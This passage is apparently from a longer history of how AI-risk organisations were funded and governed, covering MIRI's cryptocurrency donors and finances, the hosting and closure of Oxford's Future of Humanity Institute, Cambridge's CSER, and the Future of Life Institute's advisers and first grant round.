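MIRI lists twelve contributors who have each given at least $500,000. Five of them are cryptocurrency developers or investors: Jed McCaleb, Vitalik Buterin and three anonymous investors in Ethereum, which Buterin co-founded. These donors had become rich recently and quickly, and many people in their circles already read Yudkowsky. They could also give tokens directly. Under American tax law, a donor who has held such an asset for more than a year can normally give it to a public charity, deduct its full market value and pay no tax on the gain. A gift to a private foundation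 would usually bring a much smaller deduction, so MIRI's status as a public charity was valuable to them.

McCaleb, who had helped to develop the Ripple payment system, gave MIRI some of that system's currency, XRP, in about 2014. In June or July 2017 an anonymous investor gave ether, the currency of Ethereum, which brought in about $1 million, and that December Buterin gave ether worth $763,970. Each ether gift was larger than Open Philanthropy's first grant, and neither donor appears to have commissioned a review of MIRI's papers.

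According to its *Financial Statements* for 2024, MIRI records donated cryptocurrency at its market value on the day of the gift, and records a gain or loss when it sells. If the price falls before the sale, MIRI's tax return shows the original value as a contribution and the decline as a loss. The loss of $129,329 on asset sales in 2014 may have come from XRP, whose price fell steeply that year, although the return does not identify the assets. At the end of 2024 MIRI held $136,083 in cryptocurrency, less than 1% of its assets.

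MIRI received its largest gifts in May 2021. A donor MIRI has never named gave MKR, a token from a lending system built on Ethereum, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829. Buterin gave 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159, in the same month as his far larger gift to the Future of Life Institute. MIRI's revenue for the year reached $25.6 million, more than three times its previous record.

The anonymous donor allowed MIRI to spend up to $2.5 million in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million only from 2025. The audited accounts fit this schedule. At the end of 2024, MIRI's donors had restricted $6.25 million of its $15.2 million in net assets, down from $9.0 million a year before. The condition stopped the directors from expanding too fast after a windfall, but it also gave someone with no seat on the board some control over MIRI's budget for four years. The directors presumably know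 who the donor is, but outsiders cannot check whether this person had interests, such as shares in an AI company, that might conflict with MIRI's work.

The table gives the main figures since the change of name, from ProPublica. The last column divides net assets by that year's spending.

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year end | Years of spending in hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
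| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $702,093 | $1,778,189 | 2.5 |
| 2014 | $1,237,556 | $947,787 | $2,186,119 | 2.3 |
| 2015 | $1,584,114 | $1,652,563 | $2,256,838 | 1.4 |
| 2016 | $2,277,661 | $1,764,736 | $3,103,359 | 1.8 |
| 2017 | $5,846,451 | $2,123,167 | $7,646,931 | 3.6 |
| 2018 | $5,518,515 | $3,660,550 | $8,905,891 | 2.4 |
| 2019 | $4,548,281 | $6,050,067 | $8,620,818 | 1.4 |
| 2020 | $7,629,217 | $7,715,556 | $9,558,726 | 1.2 |
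| 2021 | $25,771,321 | $6,805,494 | $29,612,703 | 4.4 |
| 2022 | $1,598,557 | $5,329,275 | $23,759,962 | 4.5 |
| 2023 | $1,200,992 | $6,882,810 | $19,657,902 | 2.9 |
| 2024 | $595,907 | $6,508,701 | $15,242,215 | 2.3 |

MIRI's spending rose elevenfold between 2013 and 2020. Even in 2020, its tightest year financially since it changed its name, it had enough money to cover more than a year's costs, compared with less than six months' at the end of 2011.

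### Living on reserves

Open Philanthropy did not renew its last large grant to MIRI, which covered 2020 and 2021, and does not seem to have published a reason. The simplest explanation is that MIRI no longer needed the money, since by the end of 2021 it could have operated for more than four years without another gift. MIRI says it ran no fundraisers for six years because of the donations it received in 2020 and 2021. But Open Philanthropy also had reason to be cautious, because MIRI had just abandoned the research programme that the grants had helped to fund and was turning to public advocacy, which a funder would have to judge by different standards.

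Contributions fell by 98% between 2021 and 2024. In 2024 MIRI received $422,338 in grants and $173,568 in other donations, less in total than the $619,340 it earned from interest and dividends. For three years, then, its managers could plan their work without persuading anyone to pay for it, which the early Singularity Institute could not do. Donors who disliked the new strategy could also do little to change it by withholding gifts.

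Some of MIRI's advocacy counts as lobbying, for which it has chosen the numerical limit under section 501(h). On its 2024 return, MIRI reported $56,933 of lobbying, against a ceiling of $475,435, and $232,701 of lobbying for 2023. These amounts are small because most of its persuasion, such as explaining a danger to the public or answering a legislator's questions about it, does not ask for a vote on a particular bill and so does not count as lobbying.

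MIRI had planned a fundraiser for 2024 but postponed it because it still had just over two years of reserves (MIRI 2024). It appealed to the public in December 2025, after Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book cost more to produce and promote than it earned for MIRI. MIRI expected to end 2025 with $10 million, having spent $7.1 million that year. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, and it wanted two years' costs in reserve, or $16 million, so it set a target of $6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker financed largely by Jaan Tallinn, promised to match the first $1.6 million.

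The drive brought in $1.8 million from about 350 donors, plus the whole match. The total of $3.4 million was 57% of the target but still MIRI's best result from a fundraiser, according to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Most of the money from individuals arrived on or after 25 December, including $582,427 on the last day. New donors outnumbered returning ones 195 to 155, though the latter gave 62% of the money. The institute's new message had evidently reached people who were not reached by its research. MIRI thought a weak cryptocurrency market might have held back some of its usual supporters.

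Two people then gave almost four times as much as the whole fundraiser had raised. In January 2026 a donor offered $2.9 million to make up the rest of the fundraiser's target, and Moskovitz gave $10 million soon afterwards. The first donor is probably the anonymous Ethereum investor whom MIRI has added to its list of top contributors for 2026. Together, the fundraiser and the two gifts brought in $16.3 million and roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Moskovitz supplied 61% of that total, and the 350 donors to the public appeal supplied 11%.

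MIRI credits the $10 million to Moskovitz personally and does not mention Open Philanthropy. Either way, Moskovitz, whose money had helped fund the earlier grants, was again MIRI's most important supporter. He was now paying mainly for a campaign, whereas in 2016 Open Philanthropy had asked academics to review MIRI's mathematics.

### The public support test on MIRI's figures

Although MIRI relies on so few people, it met the ordinary one-third public support test, reporting 66.13% for 2024 and 74.27% for 2023. The calculation below, from Schedule A of the 2024 return, covers the five years from 2020 to 2024.

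| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contributions reported on the five returns | $36,795,994 |
| Contributions counted on Schedule A | $16,327,484 |
| Interest, dividends and similar income | $1,741,506 |
| **Total support** | **$18,068,990** |
| Most that a capped donor can count for (2%) | $361,380 |
| Gifts above the cap, which MIRI subtracts | $4,378,600 |
| **Public support** | **$11,948,884** |
| **Public support percentage** | **66.13%** |

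The first two lines differ by more than $20 million. Nearly all of the difference comes from 2021, when MIRI received $25,771,321 but reported only $5,307,865 on Schedule A. MIRI must have excluded the rest as "unusual grants", although it gave no explanation.

The gifts it omitted for 2021 were fairly clearly the anonymous donor's tokens and Buterin's ether. The missing sum is $20,463,456. At the values MIRI announced, the two gifts came to $19,970,988, which is $492,468 less. MIRI also reported a loss of $495,133 on asset sales that year, so the gifts were probably worth about $20.46 million when they arrived and lost a little value before MIRI sold them.

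If MIRI had counted these gifts, its total support would have been $38.5 million and the cap about $771,000. Each of the two donors would have added at most that amount to public support while adding millions to the total. If neither had given anything else in the period, and only one other donor was over the cap, the public support percentage would have been about 36%, barely enough to pass. The exclusion therefore kept the large gifts from lowering MIRI's percentage, which is the purpose of the rule. Both donors had given before, in 2017 and 2018, so their support was not entirely unexpected, but MIRI had no reason from its history to expect gifts of that size.

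Open Philanthropy's 2020 award was worth $7.7 million, or about $6.2 million without Delo's share. If all of that $6.2 million had come from a single capped donor, MIRI would have had to subtract at least $5.8 million for it alone, but it subtracted only $4.4 million for all its donors together. Some of the money must therefore have counted in full, most likely because it passed, without being earmarked, through another publicly supported charity, such as one that manages donor-advised funds.

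The reported 66% is therefore correct under the rules, but it is a poor guide to how many people MIRI depended on. Moskovitz's gift could make the rules important again. If MIRI's only support from 2022 to 2026 were the contributions and investment income already reported to 2024, the 2025 fundraiser and the two gifts of early 2026, total support would be $21 million and the cap about $419,000. Even if everyone else's gifts counted in full, the percentage would be only 36%, and it would fall to 31% if the cap also applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's match. In practice MIRI will receive other donations, and it may be able to count Moskovitz's money in full or exclude it as unusual. A single failure would not make MIRI a private foundation.

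### The board and Yudkowsky's pay

MIRI's board had five voting members in 2024. They were Yudkowsky, who chaired it, Soares, now MIRI's president, and Blake Borgeson, Edwin Evans and Anna Salamon, none of whom MIRI paid. Malo Bourgon, the chief executive, was not a voting member. The membership had hardly changed in years. Yudkowsky, Evans, Salamon and Borgeson appear on every tax return since 2018, and Soares was listed as a director by 2021.

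MIRI counts the three unpaid directors as independent. On Form 990, this means roughly that they receive no pay from the charity and have no significant business with it, so even a large donor can qualify. Evans, a large donor since the institute's early years, and Borgeson are both on the published list of larger donors to the 2025 appeal. Salamon had worked for the institute as a researcher. All three know MIRI well and have good reason to want it to succeed, but they came from among its own supporters and staff.

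Evans chaired the board until Yudkowsky replaced him between the tax returns for 2022 and 2023. Yudkowsky's pay rose from $125,000 in 2017 to $188,233 in 2022, then tripled to $573,477 in 2023 and reached $599,970 in 2024. His 2024 pay was two and a half times the chief executive's salary, 9% of MIRI's spending, and slightly more than all the contributions MIRI received that year.

According to the return, MIRI's board set the pay of officers and directors by discussion and a vote, after receiving reports that included industry salary data. Directors declared their conflicts of interest and took no part in decisions where they had one. If Yudkowsky and Soares both stood aside, Borgeson, Evans and Salamon made the decision. Under the tax rules, pay is presumed reasonable if board members without a conflict approve it, and the board uses comparable figures and records its reasons at the time.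 The IRS would then have to produce evidence that the pay was unreasonable.

MIRI does not explain why it chose this amount, and has not published the salary data. There is a plausible case for it, since AI companies pay experienced researchers far more than $600,000, and MIRI had paid almost exactly this sum before, when the programmer Edward Kmett earned $599,902 in 2021. Yudkowsky had also worked for modest pay for two decades. But his work had moved from research to writing and public speaking, so salaries at AI companies may not be the right comparison.

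The figure came up repeatedly when MIRI asked the public for money. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), one critic cited it while questioning whether Yudkowsky understood deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, and argued that an organisation seeking $6 million or more to influence national policy should expect hard scrutiny of its leader. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that Yudkowsky's case did not depend on which method AI developers used, and that several respected experts thought he was worth listening to. The critic said that Sabien could hardly have agreed without risking his job.

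Others suggested that Yudkowsky was under financial pressure not to change his mind, because donations would stop if he announced that AI was safe. One supporter believed that a donor had requested Yudkowsky's high salary to free him from this pressure, but withdrew the claim after Yudkowsky explained that the donor's money was separate from his pay. It was a single cryptocurrency gift made to him personally, not through MIRI. He believed the donor partly wanted him to have enough savings to speak freely.

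Yudkowsky added that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice in public and kept his job. In 2001 he told the institute's main funder, who had been paying for rapid progress towards AI, that safety might be a serious problem. In the early 2020s he said that technical research would not be finished in time. Both episodes show that donors would follow him through a large change of plan, but each time he told them the danger was greater than they had thought, which gave them a stronger reason to keep paying.

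## Institutes inside universities: Oxford and Cambridge

Researchers in Britain with similar concerns set up their institutes inside universities, so they answered to people they had not chosen, whereas at MIRI a founder chairs the board that employs him. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at Oxford in 2005 under Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who also advised the Singularity Institute. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) followed at Cambridge in 2012. Neither was a separate legal body, so the university employed the staff, received the gifts and signed the contracts, and it could close the institute. Oxford closed FHI in April 2024, with a large part of the institute's biggest grant unspent.

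### What the host supplies and what it controls

Oxford and Cambridge are charities under English law, so a new institute inside either can take donations without applying for charitable status. Because England has no equivalent of the American public support test, a university institute can depend on a single donor without losing any tax advantage. Gifts to an institute legally go to the university. When Open Philanthropy recommended £323,646 for Allan Dafoe's research at FHI on the global politics of AI, it named the University of Oxford as the recipient.

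The host university also runs the payroll, provides offices and lends the institute its name. It gives researchers access to academic grants that a small independent charity would struggle to win. The European Union paid for FHI's first major project, a study of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008. The European Research Council later awarded €2 million for work on how to make decisions under extreme uncertainty. From 2018, FHI gave scholarships to Oxford doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology.

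In return, the host decides whom the institute may hire and on what terms. FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and some of its appointment panels included faculty members from outside the institute. Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI from 2006 until it closed, writes in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose subject belonged to another faculty, and very hard to appoint anyone without a conventional academic career. This was a serious problem because FHI wanted computer scientists and mathematicians as well as philosophers.

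Dismissing staff was "basically impossible within the University", so FHI offered contracts of two or three years and renewed only about 30% of them. Bostrom could therefore take a chance on unusual candidates. But short contracts also made the institute easy to close, because the university could let them expire.

Bostrom was FHI's director, but he was a university employee and had none of the legal power of a charity's directors. FHI also had no public accounts of its own comparable to MIRI's yearly tax returns. Most of what outsiders know about its income comes from its funders and from Sandberg's report.

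### James Martin and FHI's early money

In 2005 the information technology entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford over £70 million, at the time the largest gift in its history, according to the journalist Tom Ough's chapter on FHI, *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025). Bostrom was then a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty of Philosophy. He heard from Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher, that Martin planned to fund research on the future, and put his case to the university's fundraising office. A small part of the gift paid for a few researchers for three years.

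The money reached FHI through a new body within the university, the James Martin 21st Century School (later the Oxford Martin School), which supported FHI for about a decade. Martin spoke up for FHI on his visits to Oxford and followed its research. The school wanted its institutes to show how their work could affect policy.

| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
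| Martin School, future technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £760,000 |
| Open Philanthropy, general support | 2017 | £1.62 million |
| Open Philanthropy, several awards over three years | 2018 | Up to £13.43 million |

The first four rows come from Sandberg, who puts the Martin School's share of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 at 60%, with Amlin and private donors each giving 20%. The rows total about £4.2 million, or less than £400,000 a year. His breakdown evidently leaves out research grants such as those from the European Union.

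In its first years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They felt obliged to write papers that other academics would recognise, and sometimes to work on less important subjects to pay the bills. A commenter from that period, whose comment Sandberg reproduces, complained that a shortage of private money forced FHI to "chase academic funding pots", and worried that private donors would then hold the less relevant work against the institute.

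This pressure had some advantages. FHI's count for November 2005 to July 2007 was 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books. A donor could look these up and ask a specialist about them, whereas Holden Karnofsky complained in 2012 that the Singularity Institute published little for its size. FHI did some of its work mainly to satisfy funders, but even that work showed its staff could meet ordinary academic standards.

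Along with its money, Amlin also gave FHI the task of finding out whether an error in one mathematical model of catastrophes could damage the whole insurance industry at once, since insurers relied on the same few models. FHI studied the problem and helped produce a scoring system for the risk in 2015. Sandberg thought the work useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later passed it to another collaboration at Oxford.

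### Open Philanthropy's grants

FHI's income rose sharply after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014. In 2015, FHI researchers received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants, which was funded largely by Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy then became FHI's most important donor.

The 2017 grant was for £1,620,452, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Humanity Institute*. FHI planned to put £1 million of it into unrestricted reserves, which would raise them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, and to spend the rest on junior staff. Open Philanthropy (2017) put FHI's yearly costs at around £1 million, so the reserves would grow from about four months of spending to about sixteen.

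The 2018 awards were far larger. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) called them the largest donation in the Faculty of Philosophy's history, with £6 million committed at the start. Open Philanthropy lists the maximum as £13,428,434 over three years, for work on AI, biosecurity and long-term strategy. If FHI had received all of it on schedule, it would have had about £4.5 million a year, which is more than the first four sources in the table had given in total.

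Part of this money depended on FHI hiring people successfully. The condition was sensible for a donor who did not want funds to go unused, but the faculty controlled hiring. If it stopped appointments, FHI would also lose some of the income.

FHI grew to about 40 staff before the pandemic. By July 2022 it had received over $20 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*. Like MIRI, it depended on one funder, but its director could not decide alone how to spend the money.

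### CSER's founders and advisers

CSER's three founders had more standing than most people who start a research centre. Huw Price held a chair of philosophy at Cambridge. Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, had been president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. Jaan Tallinn, by then also a large donor to the Singularity Institute, provided seed money. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had managed FHI, became CSER's founding executive director, and Sandberg credits him with getting the centre established.

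CSER later raised money from foundations as well as individuals. The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for a programme on extreme technological risks. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, gave £10 million for a separate but closely linked institute, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. It started in 2016 with Oxford among its partners. Large foundations normally want a university to administer grants of this size, and few groups as new as CSER could have attracted such grants without a university.

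The centre's advisers included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the cosmologist Max Tegmark, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the philosopher Peter Singer and the statistician David Spiegelhalter. Bostrom and Musk were also advisers. The group was more scientific than the Singularity Institute's advisers of 2011, and it included an outside authority on AI, Russell. Hawking and Spiegelhalter already worked at Cambridge, so they could help the centre within the university as well as in the newspapers. The advisers had no more legal control over the centre than Peter Thiel had over the Singularity Institute.

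Senior academics at Cambridge had more say over CSER. Ó hÉigeartaigh later recalled a board of professors who mostly worked outside the field and whose views often differed from his. He was well below the rank of professor and had to carry out a vision that he shared with many others. Bostrom had far more freedom to set FHI's direction. Having less freedom limits the damage a director can do if he is wrong, but it also makes it harder for him to pursue an unpopular idea that turns out to be right.

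### Buying help through an outside charity

University groups often had money but could not spend it quickly. An institute that needed a programmer for three months might have to define the post, advertise it and wait for the university to approve a contract, by which time it might no longer need one.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which the mathematician Andrew Critch founded in California in 2017, offered university research groups a way to get help without going through the university's administration. It is a 501(c)(3) public charity with its own donors, including Tallinn. It first helped Stuart Russell's research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and later worked with other groups, including FHI and CSER. A group tells BERI what it needs, such as a research assistant, a software engineer, an editor, equipment or a workshop venue, and BERI pays for it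 directly, at no charge to the group. The researchers direct the work, but the money never enters the university's accounts, so the university does not have to accept a grant or create a job.

FHI ran into this problem in 2020, when Jan Kulveit led a project there that forecast the spread of Covid-19 during the first wave. He wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, and a philanthropic donor offered the money. Kulveit told Ough that the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because FHI would have used it to hire outside software engineers. The expansion never happened. An outside charity can hire engineers in days, although it would still have needed the funds and a willing supervisor at FHI.

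Open Philanthropy used a similar route to fund FHI's own administration and operations. By its own account, it recommended $400,000 and paid it through a separate British charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute* dates the grant to November 2021, about a year after FHI's hiring difficulties became acute.

An outside charity cannot make someone a member of the host university or renew a researcher's contract, and if the host closes the group, the charity has nobody left to help. It also weakens the host's oversight, because people may work for a university group without going through the university's checks. Responsibility for them then falls on the charity's directors, who may be thousands of miles away. This risk is modest when the charity is used for a conference or a short contract, but more serious if an institute uses outside charities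 to get round a deliberate decision by its host.

### The freeze and the closure

By the late 2010s FHI fitted awkwardly into the faculty that housed it. According to Ough, it was larger than the faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Several staff members told him that relations worsened after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. The chair declined Ough's request for comment.

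In late 2020 Oxford stopped the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from hiring. FHI's staff also reported a freeze on fundraising, and the institute's closing statement attributes both measures to the Faculty of Philosophy. FHI occasionally negotiated exceptions to the hiring freeze. The fundraising freeze probably had exceptions too, since Open Philanthropy lists an award of $3,121,861 for FHI's research scholars in 2021, unless FHI had arranged that money beforehand.

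FHI lost people it could not replace. Its largest team left the university in 2021 and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned. His letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated little with staff and put his own research ahead of FHI's relations with the university. Somebody passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought the letter was well-meant but told Ough that it "set us back administratively by about a year".

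Tanya Singh, who had held several senior administrative posts, left in June 2022, by which time FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size. The faculty lent the institute a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of Singh's hours, and FHI could no longer update its own website.

In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had written to the Extropian mailing list in 1996, because he had learned that a critic was likely to release it. In it he claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologised and repudiated the email, but some FHI staff disapproved of the apology's wording. The university suspended him while it investigated, and forbade him to contact his colleagues or work for FHI. When his colleagues asked about the institute's future, the university reportedly refused to discuss it with anyone except the suspended director.

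The investigation ended in August 2023. A university representative told Bostrom that the university did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. He went back to work, but late that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Researcher Lewis Hammond learned that FHI was closing in March 2024, when a university IT worker asked for his computer back. The institute closed on 16 April.

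### Why Oxford closed FHI

The university has said very little in public about the closure. Its spokesperson called it a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for an important contribution, according to *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell. In another public statement, which it also sent to Ough when he asked detailed questions, the university said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research". Neither statement gives a reason for the closure. Bostrom told Ough that the university had privately told him it lacked the capacity to manage FHI. He asked whether the email had played any part, and the university said it had not.

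Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". His best evidence is the handling of a small grant that both the funder and the university had already approved. FHI's administrators had to read and write 308 emails before the faculty put the money into an account the institute could spend from. They jokingly adopted this amount of work as a unit, "the Oxford".

But Sandberg also admits that FHI neglected university politics, misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and kept an informal structure after it had grown too large for one. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further, writing that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When he arrived in 2011, he recalled, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head administrator as a petty tyrant. He began meeting the administrator once a month, and they found a way to do nearly everything FHI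 wanted. He learned that FHI had been skipping procedures and leaving the administrator to deal with the consequences. Afterwards the administrator regularly worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines.

Ó hÉigeartaigh had left FHI well before the freeze, so his account does not show that monthly meetings would have saved the institute. He accepted that relations may have become too bad for meetings to help. Another former colleague, who had dealt with the faculty for three and a half years, took his view seriously but divided the blame differently. Ó hÉigeartaigh's account still makes it unlikely that the faculty was hostile from the beginning.

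FHI and the faculty quarrelled partly because they had different ideas of good work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world. The faculty was used to replacing a retiring specialist in ancient philosophy with another one, but Bostrom wanted to hire quickly and change subjects when a more important one appeared. One former staff member wondered whether Oxford's philosophers envied FHI's fame and money, but offered no evidence.

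The email cannot explain the freeze, which began more than two years earlier. Nor can the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which became public in late 2022 and embarrassed the whole effective altruism movement, including FHI. But both may have made the university less willing to rescue the institute, whatever it told Bostrom.

The university's private reason partly matches Sandberg's complaint. He writes that much of the 2018 grant went unspent because the faculty had too few administrators to handle hiring and then froze hiring altogether. A faculty organised around teaching philosophy was probably never equipped to run an institute with 40 staff and millions of pounds. However, a shortage of administrators is a strange reason to forbid fundraising, since donors were willing to pay for administrators and Open Philanthropy did so in 2021. Most likely, the faculty lacked administrative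 capacity and no longer trusted FHI enough to let it supply more.

FHI's senior staff discussed appointing a chief executive to take over management from Bostrom, joining one of Oxford's colleges, or leaving the university. They also negotiated with the Faculty of Physics about transferring there, and suspected the philosophers of blocking the move. They could have become independent, as the AI governance team had, but they were reluctant to give up Oxford's name.

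Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with new staff and a promise of "big-picture thinking" about AI. The faculty was evidently still willing to have philosophers work on the subject.

### What a host's oversight is worth

University oversight would probably have helped most against the 2009 theft from the Singularity Institute. A university's finance office does not report to the institute's founder, so a thief would have to deceive people outside a small circle of colleagues. The procedures that delayed FHI's small grant for so long would also make money hard to steal.

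A host university can also investigate an institute's director. At MIRI, a complaint about Yudkowsky would go to the board he chairs. Oxford could suspend Bostrom, examine his conduct and clear him, and people outside FHI had more reason to believe the result. But the suspension also hurt FHI, because it left no one to negotiate for the institute for about seven months.

Oxford's supervision did less to check whether FHI's research was right. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar there, told Ough that a good part of it was poor and perhaps harmful to the understanding of global risks. She also thought Bostrom was too autocratic to lead an institute in such a political setting. The university criticised FHI's staff for using Gmail and for travelling without risk assessments, but these rules did not address her concerns. Academic panels and journals could judge individual researchers and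 papers, but nobody at Oxford was responsible for assessing whether FHI was making human extinction less likely, which would have been very difficult to determine.

Donors have less influence over a university than over a small charity. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, and FHI's staff told Ough that the request was badly received. The largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history was still small compared with the university's yearly income of billions of pounds. MIRI could hardly have ignored a similar request from the same funder. A university's ability to refuse donors protects academic independence when they want something improper, but it also meant that FHI's funders could not keep the institute open.

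The directors of a research charity have a legal duty to pursue its stated purpose, whereas a university's governors have to consider the whole university and may close an institute that is doing good work if it takes up too much of a faculty's time. FHI had no members or board of its own to contest its closure, and Oxford did not have to publish its reasons.

CSER outlasted FHI, the older of the two. In 2023 Cambridge appointed Matthew Connelly, an American historian, to direct it, and placed it in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity together with the Leverhulme centre. CSER's founders included a Cambridge professor and a former head of a Cambridge college, so it began with much stronger connections to its university than FHI had to Oxford. Some of FHI's admirers think CSER gave up intellectual independence in exchange for security. Ó hÉigeartaigh disagrees, though he concedes that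 he would have had more control if he had waited until he was a professor and founded a smaller centre.

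## The Future of Life Institute: famous advisers and two large gifts

Most founders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) worked at universities, but they set it up as an independent American charity and served as its directors. Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became president when it opened in March 2014. The other founders were Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Viktoriya Krakovna of Harvard, who later joined DeepMind; Meia Chita-Tegmark of Boston University, who is married to Tegmark; and Jaan Tallinn, who had also helped to start CSER. In its first year FLI received $201,329, spent $22,410 and paid none of its directors, according to *Future Of Life Institute*, ProPublica's summary of its tax returns.

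Tegmark and Aguirre already had experience of making grants with donors' money. In 2005 they founded the Foundational Questions Institute, a charity that funds research in physics and cosmology through themed rounds of grants. The John Templeton Foundation, which wants to reconcile science and religion, provided $6.2 million to start it. Tegmark said the money came without conditions, and even critics of Templeton such as the physicist Sean Carroll were satisfied that the new charity was independent. It has since made 234 grants worth $27 million. Its board of directors is responsible for financial and legal oversight, while its scientific advisory council has the defined job of helping to plan programmes.

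### The advisers

FLI introduced itself to the public on 24 May 2014 with a panel discussion at MIT. In a notice of the event, the Future of Humanity Institute described Tallinn, the biologist George Church, the actor Alan Alda and the physicist Frank Wilczek as "board members". Of the four, only Tallinn was a director. The others sat on FLI's scientific advisory board.

The table groups twelve advisers by profession. Their names come from two press reports from January 2015, The Register's *Hawking and friends* and Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*, and from a 2022 copy of the encyclopaedia article *Future of Life Institute*, which gives the board's size as fourteen.

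| Profession | Advisers |
|---|---|
| AI researchers | Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi |
| Physicists and astronomers | Stephen Hawking (until his death in 2018), Martin Rees, Frank Wilczek, Saul Perlmutter, Sandra Faber |
| Biologist | George Church |
| Philosopher | Nick Bostrom |
| Entrepreneur | Elon Musk |
| Actors | Alan Alda, Morgan Freeman |

The physicists and astronomers outnumbered the AI researchers, which reflects the founders' field. But Russell and Rossi were leading figures in AI, and the Singularity Institute's early advisory board had nobody of similar standing from outside its own circle.

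The advisers mostly helped FLI get attention. Alda moderated the opening event, and Church and Wilczek spoke at it. Hawking, Musk and Wilczek signed FLI's January 2015 open letter. In 2016 FLI was building a news service and planned to make its advisers available to comment. Open Philanthropy thought this might improve press coverage of AI. It gave FLI $100,000 in general support that year, though it doubted that the news service or a planned campaign against investment in nuclear weapons would achieve much.

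There is no sign that the advisers wrote the public letters or chose which grants to make. According to FLI's *Finances*, its directors and staff decide its policy positions. By September 2026, FLI's list of people included directors and staff but no advisers.

### Musk's $10 million and the first grants

In January 2015 FLI brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico to discuss the technology's long-term future. Afterwards it published a letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The more than 150 initial signatories included research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, and the founders of DeepMind. On 15 January Musk pledged $10 million for such research. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the announcement, published in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015).

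FLI was still run by volunteers. According to its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), it would judge the applications and recommend grants to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which would pay the universities. FLI's own contributions did not exceed $3.3 million in any year from 2015 to 2018, so no single return showed the full $10 million.

The first round offered about $6 million. Small teams could ask for roughly $100,000 to $500,000, and a new centre for AI policy could ask for up to $1.5 million. Applicants sent a short summary and a rough budget by 1 March. A panel chosen by FLI screened these and invited some applicants to submit a full proposal of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals in confidence, and a panel of scientists met in late June to rank them.

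The research had to make AI safer or more useful to society, not just more capable. FLI gave priority to work that would still matter if AI far surpassed its current abilities, and told applicants that a good candidate for its grants would usually be a poor candidate for ordinary government funding. Universities could take no more than 15% for overheads.

Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won grants. FLI announced a total of about $7 million in Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, but gave a final figure of $6.5 million in Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. The average on the lower figure was about $176,000, or $139,000 without the policy centre. These are some of the awards:

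| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | Policy research centre, shared with Cambridge | $1,500,000 |
| Wendell Wallach, Yale | Meetings on the control of autonomous machines | $180,000 |
| Anna Salamon, Center for Applied Rationality | Reasoning skills for AI researchers | $111,757 |
| Moshe Vardi, Rice | Conference on AI and work | $69,000 |
| Katja Grace, AI Impacts | Research on when advanced AI might arrive | $49,310 |

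Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that her grant, together with $8,700 from Bostrom's institute, would support one part-time researcher until September 2016.

Musk capped his contribution to the first round at $6 million and required FLI to spend it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. If the panel chose any project lasting only one or two years, some of the third year's money would go unused. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which paid for more projects and made room for shorter ones. Its programme officer, Howie Lempel, also helped about ten teams fit their budgets to Musk's three-year schedule.

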